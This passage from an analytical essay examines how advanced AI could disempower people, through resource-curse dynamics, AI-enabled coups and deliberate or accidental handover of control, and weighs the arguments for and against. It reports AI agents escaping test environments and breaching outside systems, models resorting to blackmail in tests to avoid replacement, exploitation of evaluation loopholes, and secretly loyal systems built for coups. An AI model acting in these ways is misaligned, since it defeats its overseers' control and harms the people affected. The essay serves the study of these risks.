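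Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reused the same data and models. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of them. A result that appears only after researchers divide the period deserves some caution, but there is a reason for this division. The result also fits the intelligence curse well, because oil seems to have hindered democracy once oil revenue funded the government.

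In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross also draws a narrower conclusion than the title of his first paper might suggest, reporting robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This pattern does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article in the Journal of International Affairs, cites Thad Dunning's findings that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

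There is reasonable evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power, but much less that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. The comparison between oil and AI therefore gives more reason to expect one-party rule in China to last than to expect elections in the United States to end. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what happens when that need also disappears.

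### What Norway shows

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people have kept firm democratic control of the government. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had a capable, largely honest bureaucracy when it discovered oil. Good institutions seem to work much better if they exist before the money arrives.

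Another reason for Norway's success may be that it still gets much of its tax revenue from its people. *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers the group's 38 mostly rich member countries. It shows that Norway got 28.8% of its tax revenue from company profits in 2023, compared with an OECD average of 11.9%. But Norway also got 45.2% from personal income tax and social security contributions, not far below the average of 49.2%. Because Norway's taxes are high overall, these two came to about 19% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, compared with an average of about 17%.

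Norway therefore continued to depend on people who work. Its example shows that a democracy can receive enormous wealth from a resource and share it widely, but not that democracy would survive in a state that did not need its citizens' work.

Relying on one industry also makes a government's revenue depend on how well that industry does. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, Norway's company tax receipts fell by 2.2% of GDP in 2024, which reduced total tax revenue by 1.4% of GDP. A government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would have good reason to keep those companies happy.

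### A state's revenue before and after

The earlier example can show how far the source of a government's tax revenue might shift from workers to capital owners. In that example, total pay stays at 60 while output grows from 100 to 619 in ten years, so capital owners' income rises from 40 to 559. Suppose the country starts out taxing like the average OECD member, its tax rates on wages and profits stay the same, and all other taxes grow in line with output.

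| Source of tax | At the start | Share of all tax | After ten years | Share of all tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax and social contributions | 16.6 | 49% | 16.6 | 11% |
| Company profits | 4.0 | 12% | 55.9 | 36% |
| Goods and services | 10.5 | 31% | 65.0 | 42% |
| Property and other taxes | 2.6 | 8% | 16.1 | 10% |
| Total | 33.7 | 100% | 153.6 | 100% |

The example counts all personal income tax and social contributions as taxes on work. This somewhat overstates labour's share, because people also pay them on pensions, investments and self-employment. But the OECD (2025) found that employees' pay was the main source of personal income tax in all 29 countries it examined.

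This treasury collects more than four times as much as before and could provide generously for everyone, but the government has far less financial reason to care whether people can work. At the start, a government that ruined its workforce would lose about half its revenue. After ten years it would lose about a tenth, plus whatever tax those workers paid on their purchases. This change does not depend much on the assumption about spending. If taxes on goods and services brought in no more than at the start, taxes on work would still make up only 17% of the total.

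Without growth, the shift would be more painful. If output stayed at 100 while pay fell from 60 to 10, revenue would drop from 33.7 to about 25 at the same tax rates. To make up the difference from profits alone, the government would have to double its tax rate on them, taking more from the people it had come to depend on. Drago and Laine add that governments compete, so a country that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income might fall behind those that did not.

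### Why seizing power has taken many people

Gradual disempowerment would take years and would not require anyone to plan it, but a small group could also deliberately exploit the state's declining need for people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators rely on others, because military force requires soldiers and government action requires civil servants.

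The leaders of a coup are usually few, so they need some army units to act for them and the rest to stay in barracks. Then they need officials to keep paying salaries and running the railways. Any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Repression depends on such cooperation for longer, since the police must be willing to keep arresting people, possibly including their own neighbours.

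Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways someone could stage a coup using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build the systems could make them secretly loyal to him, so that they pass every test, enter service across the armed forces and later act on his orders. Or a small group could keep the most capable models for itself and outmatch everyone else in planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

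Alignment would not prevent such a coup, because the plotters would want AI that obeys them. But they would also have to hold the streets and the ministries, which will take human troops until drones and robots can replace most soldiers.

Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard, as the history of military coups shows, and engineers might be able to build machines that reject unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript does. But machines can refuse only if their builders give them that ability and nobody later removes it, while human soldiers can refuse whether or not their commanders like it. The gradual and sudden dangers are connected because each time an army replaces a unit with machines to save money, it loses people who could have refused such orders.

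### Would votes, shares or AI advisers protect people?

Citizens of a fully automated democracy would still have the vote, and pensioners show that people can have political influence without working. Governments are often reluctant to cut pensions because retired people vote. Perhaps everybody could live on something like a pension, and elections could go on as before.

But an election only decides who governs if the losers leave office. One reason they leave is that officials, police and soldiers would probably stop obeying them if they stayed, and AI could replace those people. Pensioners also live among workers, who expect to retire themselves and can use their own leverage to defend the system. If nobody had such leverage, the vote would depend on the rulers' goodwill or on machines built to enforce the result. The vote would probably protect people well at first, especially in countries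 with strong courts, and voters could use that time to write rules for later.

People could also own shares in AI companies, directly or through a national fund like Norway's. This would replace lost wages and, in principle, let citizens direct the companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would preserve human influence. A share is a legal claim that depends on the state's willingness to enforce it, and a government can confiscate shares in a way it cannot confiscate a worker's willingness to work. Owners might also understand less and less of what their companies do, and leave decisions to AI because owners who decide for themselves earn lower returns. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, raises the wider worry that labour-replacing AI makes existing powers more effective and more entrenched.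 Spreading shares more evenly would only partly change that.

A more optimistic objection is that aligned AI would itself prevent disempowerment. A faithful AI adviser would notice that its user was losing influence, warn her, and negotiate or campaign on her behalf. Millions of advisers could also organise joint action far more easily than people can, which matters because large, scattered groups often lose to small, organised ones. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among the possible safeguards.

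However, good advice does not give people leverage. A ward with an excellent lawyer remains under guardianship unless a court will hear the case and make the guardian obey. Advisers might even recommend steps that together disempower people. If a firm's competitors are automating, an honest adviser may tell the owner to automate too, even though the owner would prefer that nobody did. Advisers could solve this by arranging a binding agreement, but somebody would have to enforce it. They would help most while people still have power but use it badly because they lack information or organisation, so it matters how soon such advisers arrive.

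Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that make the danger worse and none that hold it back, as though people would not resist their own decline. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the screenwriters' union that went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. The workers now under threat include highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely, because he expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Communist Party controls how China uses AI.

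This is a strong reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but people's power would still depend on being needed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed them. People have a much better chance if they resist while employers and governments depend on them than if they wait. This is especially true if AI-equipped security forces could later hold off a revolution, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Conflict could also speed up automation if, as Jedlička expects, people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry form a bloc to defend it.

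Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stick to their choice. A country might decide to keep people in its army and ministries because people can refuse orders. This would be more expensive and slower, and the country could not be sure that its rivals would do the same.

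## Could AI systems seize control, or be handed it?

A country that puts AI systems in its army and ministries has to rely on them to obey. If the systems pursued goals of their own, they might seize control from the people who installed them. Even if every system obeyed, people could hand over control by leaving more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take it back.

### The argument for seizure

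Dung's paper on near-term disempowerment sets out the case for seizure as a chain of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which link is false. Slightly simplified, the premises are:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that would permanently disempower humanity if it tried.
2. If people can build such AI, somebody will.
3. At least one of these systems will be misaligned.
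4. At least one misaligned system will try to disempower humanity, because gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.
5. Nobody will stop it in time.

Dung treats the fifth premise as true almost by definition, because he calls a system "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. Doubts about whether people could stop such a system therefore apply to the first premise, which is a much stronger claim than it seems.

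The second premise rests on profit, military rivalry and the spread of technology. Computing gets cheaper and new methods are hard to keep secret, so Dung expects many companies and governments to be able to build such AI soon after the first one can.

This makes the third premise easier to satisfy, because a single failure is enough. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of aligning their system, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them succeeded. Dung thinks alignment could fail because developers leave something important out when they specify a goal, or because the system learns the right goal in training but pursues a different one in unfamiliar situations. Developers now correct such failures by trial and error, but a system that could defeat its developers would have a reason to behave well until it was ready to act against them.

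Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though they expect extinction. They stress that training adjusts billions of numbers until a model behaves as its developers want, but engineers do not write its goals directly, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue in other situations. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that they now also satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners.

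The fourth premise explains why a strange goal would be dangerous. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't seek power for its own sake, but it can make more paperclips with more metal, and none if somebody switches it off.

Dung suggests that readers give each premise a probability. If someone thinks each of the first four is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion is at least 41% likely. At 60% each, it is at least 13% likely. These are minimums because humanity could also lose control in other ways, for instance if terrorists deliberately built a hostile system. Moderate doubts about several premises greatly reduce the estimated risk, but not enough to ignore it.

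### Which premise the critics reject

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Brenden Lake and his colleagues dispute the first premise, arguing that present methods lack something essential to intelligence, such as an understanding of cause and effect. Dung replies that models already have versions of these abilities, and later events favour his view. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

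A system that can prove theorems may still be unable to defeat every government on Earth. It would need factories, power stations and weapons, and other people's AI systems might oppose it. Dung considers the possibility that aligned AI could stop misaligned AI, but thinks this would require alignment to be fairly easy, the first developers to be responsible, and what they learned on weaker systems to carry over to stronger ones. Dung seems to dismiss the possibility too quickly. If many companies have systems of similar strength, a single misaligned one might be unable to seize control, and so would not be "capable" in Dung's sense.

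People who expect governments to restrain AI reject the second premise, often citing the control of nuclear weapons. Dung answers that nuclear weapons are easier to control because few states can build them, the facilities are large and visible, and nobody profits from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think somebody will build the dangerous system if nothing changes, but they want governments to prevent this by agreeing to stop.

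The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, along with Peter Railton, reject the third premise because they think intelligence and good values tend to go together. Dung accepts that an advanced system might reason about ethics better than any person, but says its conclusions might not motivate it. A con artist, for example, may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

David Thorstad objects to the fourth premise. Human motives are a mix of habits and dislikes, and most people never try to take over the world, even though power would help them get what they want. An AI system might have a similar mix of tendencies, including some that restrain it. Dung replies that current training rewards a model for maximising a single score, which should make it more single-minded than a human, though he admits significant uncertainty. However, a model trained to get a high score may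 not care about the score itself, so the reply does little to settle the disagreement.

While Thorstad questions whether AI systems would seek power at all, Bales questions whether people would lose power if the systems gained it. His doubts are about what powerful systems would do with people.

### What AI agents have done without permission

The most relevant evidence on the fourth premise is the behaviour of AI agents that exceeded their instructions. In 2025 most of this evidence came from tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. This shows that a model can pursue a high score in a way its testers did not intend, but not that it has a goal beyond the score.

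Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is more directly relevant to shutdown. In simulated companies, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their assigned goals. The researchers deliberately left the models few other options, so the experiment shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

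In July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model left their test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports. The agents also discovered one another and coordinated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and found in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring worked.

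This finding supports part of the fourth premise. Nobody had given the agents a goal that mentioned power, yet they acquired unauthorized access because it helped with their task. However, METR's finding gives no reason to think they wanted control of Hugging Face for anything beyond that task.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported. Human error was partly to blame, so the breaches are stronger evidence of poor containment than of a drive for power. They also show that OpenAI was not the only company with the problem, and MyJoyOnline describes real cyberattacks on other companies by agents from more than one developer.

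EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to make OpenAI prevent its agents from escaping test environments, and that he cites at least 80 incidents. That number suggests containment has failed repeatedly, but it comes from one side in a legal dispute. It also does not show whether the incidents were trivial lapses or serious attacks, or what the agents were trying to do.

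OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that no laboratory had solved alignment and that he gets nervous when he hears that others think they have, according to Mint. He has a commercial interest in appearing to have the problem under control, so his admission is fairly good evidence for the third premise. He also said that OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, was not an existential threat.

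Better evidence of a drive for power would be an agent that gathered money or access unrelated to its task, kept them after the task ended, and resisted correction across many settings. The incidents described here do not establish this. Dung points out that a capable system might hide such a drive. Good behaviour therefore cannot fully disprove the fourth premise, but it is not evidence for the premise either. The incidents do establish that developers have repeatedly failed to contain their own agents. This makes the first premise more plausible, because it includes the claim that people could not stop such a system.

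### How people could hand over control

People could hand control to an AI system even if it isn't misaligned. *„Mes darysime tai, ką jis panorės“*, a Lithuanian report from tv3.lt, relates how Altman described this happening by accident in an October 2025 interview. In his scenario, a model gives people good advice, which they nearly always follow. It improves until they no longer understand the advice, but the advice still turns out to be right. Anyone who wants to stay competitive must then do what the model recommends, although nobody decided to put it in charge.

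Each step in this story is sensible. If software makes fewer dosing mistakes than doctors do, a hospital protects its patients by letting the software choose the doses. A doctor can still overrule it, but she will usually be wrong when she does, and she will have to explain herself if the patient gets worse. After a while she stops overruling it. She still signs every prescription and takes the blame for mistakes, but the software decides the doses.

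The number of decisions makes this worse. Suppose a large insurer runs 30,000 AI agents that settle claims, set prices and pay suppliers, and each makes one decision a minute, or 1.8 million an hour in total. To check 1% of these, people must review 18,000 an hour. If each review takes a minute, the insurer needs 300 reviewers working at any time. If the agents run day and night and reviewers work 40 hours a week, it has to employ about 1,260. Checking every decision would require 30,000 reviewers at a time, one for each agent, and the company would have little reason to use the agents.

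A random 1% check is good at finding common faults but much worse at catching rare disasters. If 2% of all decisions were wrong, the reviewers would see about 360 mistakes in the first hour. If one decision in 100,000 would do serious damage, the agents would make 18 such decisions every hour, but reviewers would see one only about every five and a half hours, after roughly 99 others had gone through.

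The insurer could instead use software to pick out the riskiest 1% of decisions for review. If the software were good enough to catch 90% of the dangerous decisions, reviewers would get about 16 of the 18 each hour, among 18,000 cases. Each reviewer would see a dangerous decision about once in 18 hours of work, after approving more than a thousand harmless ones. Many would stop reading carefully long before then. Somebody would also have to check the software, because reviewers would see only the cases it selected.

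Reviewers can read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and software can scan it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns that this monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A reviewer with a minute to check a decision might then be able to tell whether it looks reasonable, but not why the model made it.

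Competition pushes companies to check less. A rival that reviews one decision in a thousand needs 30 reviewers at a time instead of 300, and can offer lower prices. It may suffer more disasters, but if these are rare, the difference could take years to become clear, and the careful insurer may have lost its customers by then. Regulators could require every insurer to check the same share of decisions, but this would not make the reviewers more attentive.

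Armies face the same pressure with higher stakes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. But humans can be "involved" without making most of the decisions, as with the insurer's 300 reviewers, who have no part in 99% of them.

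Delegation becomes handover when people can no longer reverse it. An insurer that delegated claims to AI agents could call back its former claims staff if it changed its mind in the first year. After ten years they would have retired or found other work, and if the company had stopped hiring juniors, nobody would have learned the job. The directors might still have the legal power to switch off the agents, but the company would stop working if they did.

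### The warnings of November 2026

In early November 2026, Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). On 18 November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or design, in EconoTimes' paraphrase. He said that he and Brockman both thought handing over control would be a "terrible idea", although they disagreed about the risks and the necessary precautions. He also said that people in Silicon Valley were increasingly contemplating or advocating it.

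Handing control to AI systems deliberately and doing so by accident call for different precautions. A law could forbid a government to appoint an AI system as head of state, and breaches would be easy to see. But that law wouldn't stop people from gradually giving up control by following an AI system's good advice a little more often each year. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that Altman has also spoken of people ceding control "intentionally or accidentally" and being unable to regain it.

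On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published "Superintelligence is Arriving", an essay quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang argues that models are now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, but still lack specialist know-how, practical connections to other systems, and experiments. He also expects AI to automate AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement because each model would help to build a better one. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control if this process had no limits, or if AI became "1000x smarter" than humans.

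Wang criticises colleagues who assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he writes, adding that avoiding one will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal points out that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he said the path "is not inevitable" and praised Meta for delaying a model for months. He also noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement.

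Part of Wang's case is weaker than it sounds. Nobody has a scale that could show a machine to be a thousand times smarter than a person, and he takes the Riemann proof as the clearest sign of a change he expects to reach nearly every field. Gaining know-how and running experiments may be slow, since a drug trial takes time however clever its designer is. But people could hand over control well before superintelligence, because the insurer's agents only have to be cheaper than its staff and about as reliable.

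Three days later, the news site Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should one day surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. An Axios follow-up, published by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), mentions an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The reporting relies largely on unnamed sources. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

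Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often clearly desirable to let it do particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. This distinction works well for the car, because a passenger who dislikes where it is going can get out, but less well for a ministry, where governing consists largely of tasks such as drafting rules, assessing applications and setting budgets. A government could end up letting AI govern without ever deciding to, by automating these tasks one at a time with a good reason for each.

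Anthropic has to decide how much of its own work to hand over to Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that the company said in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Amodei says the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, and that limits may be necessary, but he has not said where they should be. If people approve code faster than they can understand it, they may gradually stop deciding even what to build.

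These executives are also competitors. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they praise human control without changing their products. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. The executives' agreement that handover is a danger is therefore only modest evidence that it is likely. But readers can judge Altman's account of how competition would lead to handover without trusting him, and the companies' behaviour fits that account fairly well.

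### Could a perfectly aligned system be beyond control?

On 30 November, OpenAI argued that even if it built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The company uses this claim to justify limits on how far AI may surpass people. The claim also marks a change of emphasis. In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI's new team for aligning superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, presented better alignment techniques as the way to steer such a system and stop it from going rogue, according to Computerworld's *OpenAI launches new alignment division to tackle risks of superintelligent AI*. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* listed human control and alignment with human intent as separate conditions.

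One objection is that "perfectly aligned but beyond control" is a contradiction. An aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend, so if they intend to stay in control, it will help them do so and will stop when they tell it to.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the system is aligned with. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, distinguishes obedient systems, which do as they are told, from sovereign ones, which act on their own judgement of what is good and may refuse orders. A sovereign system could be aligned, in the sense of caring about people, and still be beyond their control because its designers meant it to overrule them. OpenAI's claim is plainly true of such a system, whether or not its rule would be bad.

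The claim is harder to defend for an obedient system, because people often control things they do not understand. A patient who cannot follow her surgeon's reasoning can still ask for a second opinion, look at how earlier patients fared and refuse the operation. An honest AI system could do more for her than most surgeons do, by explaining the choice in plain words and pointing out what she would object to if she knew about it.

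Delegating work to an AI system hands it control when people cannot judge the results in time. Suppose a finance minister asks an obedient system to redesign the country's pensions, and it produces a plan that no economist can follow. The system will accept her decision if she rejects the plan, but she has no basis for choosing between it and another one, and the plan's effects will not be clear for 30 years. Her only guide is the system's summary. Even a perfectly honest system has to leave nearly everything out of that summary, so her choice depends on what it omits.

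A system fully aligned with her wish to stay in control would notice this and propose smaller reforms that she could understand and reverse, then wait while she studied them. So the objection is right that, in the ideal case, perfect alignment would preserve control, but the system could act no faster than people could follow. Aguirre sees a tension in the idea of an obedient autonomous agent, and the minister's case suggests why. The system can become more autonomous only by waiting for her less, which leaves her orders with less influence over what happens.

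Several aligned systems could also produce an outcome that none of their users wanted. For example, if two countries each tell an obedient system to keep their army ahead of the other's, the arms race will accelerate. Each government would have very little control over its country's future, even though it fully controlled its own system.

OpenAI's claim is therefore right as a warning about the systems that companies and governments are likely to order, but it doesn't hold for every possible aligned system. An insurer or a ministry in a hurry could tell its system not to wait for people to understand, and the system would then be doing what its owners intended.

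## How strong are the reasons to think the danger is overstated?

An insurer or a ministry will leave its decisions to AI only if AI can make them well enough, which some researchers expect to take decades. Others accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that it would gain power over people, or that being governed by it would be so bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On the risk to human survival, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. Evidence may eventually settle those disagreements, but it cannot settle whether people should mind having good rulers whom they cannot remove.

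### Why full automation may be far off

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is minor.

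Their argument separates the invention of a method from its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations then change how they work to get the benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only the first. For example, factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. These gains barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

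Products take longest to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But their development took over two decades, because nobody could let an unsafe car practise freely on public roads. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one.

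Test scores can hide these delays. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, but the exam mostly rewards recall of legal knowledge, the thing language models do best. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession most, but that work is hard to test because it has no single right answer. Radiology gives reason for caution about forecasts of automation. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, primarily in radiology, and had hired 55% more radiologists, according to the British magazine Prospect.

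Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that automation will ever be complete. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines do not yet do. Korinek and Suh's reply, that new jobs only recombine old abilities, applies here too. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time on a particular kind of new work, controlling AI. This would keep people necessary if they had real control, but not if they were approving decisions they had no time to understand, like the insurer's reviewers.

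The two authors have since clarified which developments would change their minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in laws, customers and physical experiments, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They therefore do not expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) keeps the framework "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He thinks people should take self-improvement seriously, but he also thinks nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

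There is some evidence that AI cannot yet do research unaided. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and newer models have already replaced the ones tested.

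### What adoption, output and forecasts show

Adoption figures mostly fit the slow view. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both published in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI in just under five years and 90% in about 11. These projections are rough at best, because adoption rarely follows a straight line.

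Measuring adoption by the share of firms that use AI also counts a corner shop the same as a bank, and a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures exaggerate the speed of change because they leave out how much people use AI and what they use it for. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

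Programmers have taken up AI quickly, but it has increased their coding much more than the software that reaches users. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code each quarter as the average for 2021 to 2025. That need not mean eight times the progress, because somebody still has to decide what a program should do, check that it works and find people who want it.

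Forecasters are also fairly cautious about when AGI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Treating 2050 as the date by which experts give it even odds, the chance by then is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

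However, the same institute gives a reason to expect AGI sooner. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters who underestimated AI's results on the next year's tests may, but need not, also be underestimating its progress by 2050.

Abilities have grown faster than adoption. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), used a stricter standard of success and estimated a little over four months.

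The speed of these gains is clearest in mathematics. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Meta's Alexandr Wang remembers December 2024 as when models began to solve the hardest problems in an American school competition. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than two years later. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He also calls AI's abilities "spiky", because systems that excel at mathematics can still lack common sense.

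Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they predict slow effects even if abilities grow quickly. The gaps that Wang still sees, in know-how, connections and experiments, closely resemble the speed limits in *AI as Normal Technology*. Wang and the pair disagree about how much of the work of closing these gaps AI will do itself. Agents that write good code can probably connect themselves to a company's records, but they cannot make a parliament pass a new planning law.

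There is therefore fairly good evidence against full automation in the next few years, but much weaker evidence against it in the next few decades. The evidence also counts mainly against sudden change, whereas gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. Workers would end up just as unnecessary if the change took 40 years as if it took five. Slower change would give society more time to write protective rules, but there would be fewer moments when people felt the rules were urgent.

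Some people who reject talk of catastrophe still expect something very close to subordination. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters think AI will take over much human work without ending civilisation or overturning world politics. Some of them expect people to take part in the economy only as owners of capital and as consumers. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about work, but part of their case is a recommendation. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it. Those limits will hold if governments and companies maintain them, so this is a reason to work on keeping them rather than to assume they will last.

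### Does greater intelligence bring power?

A machine could outperform people at every intellectual task and still have no authority over anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for measuring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI.

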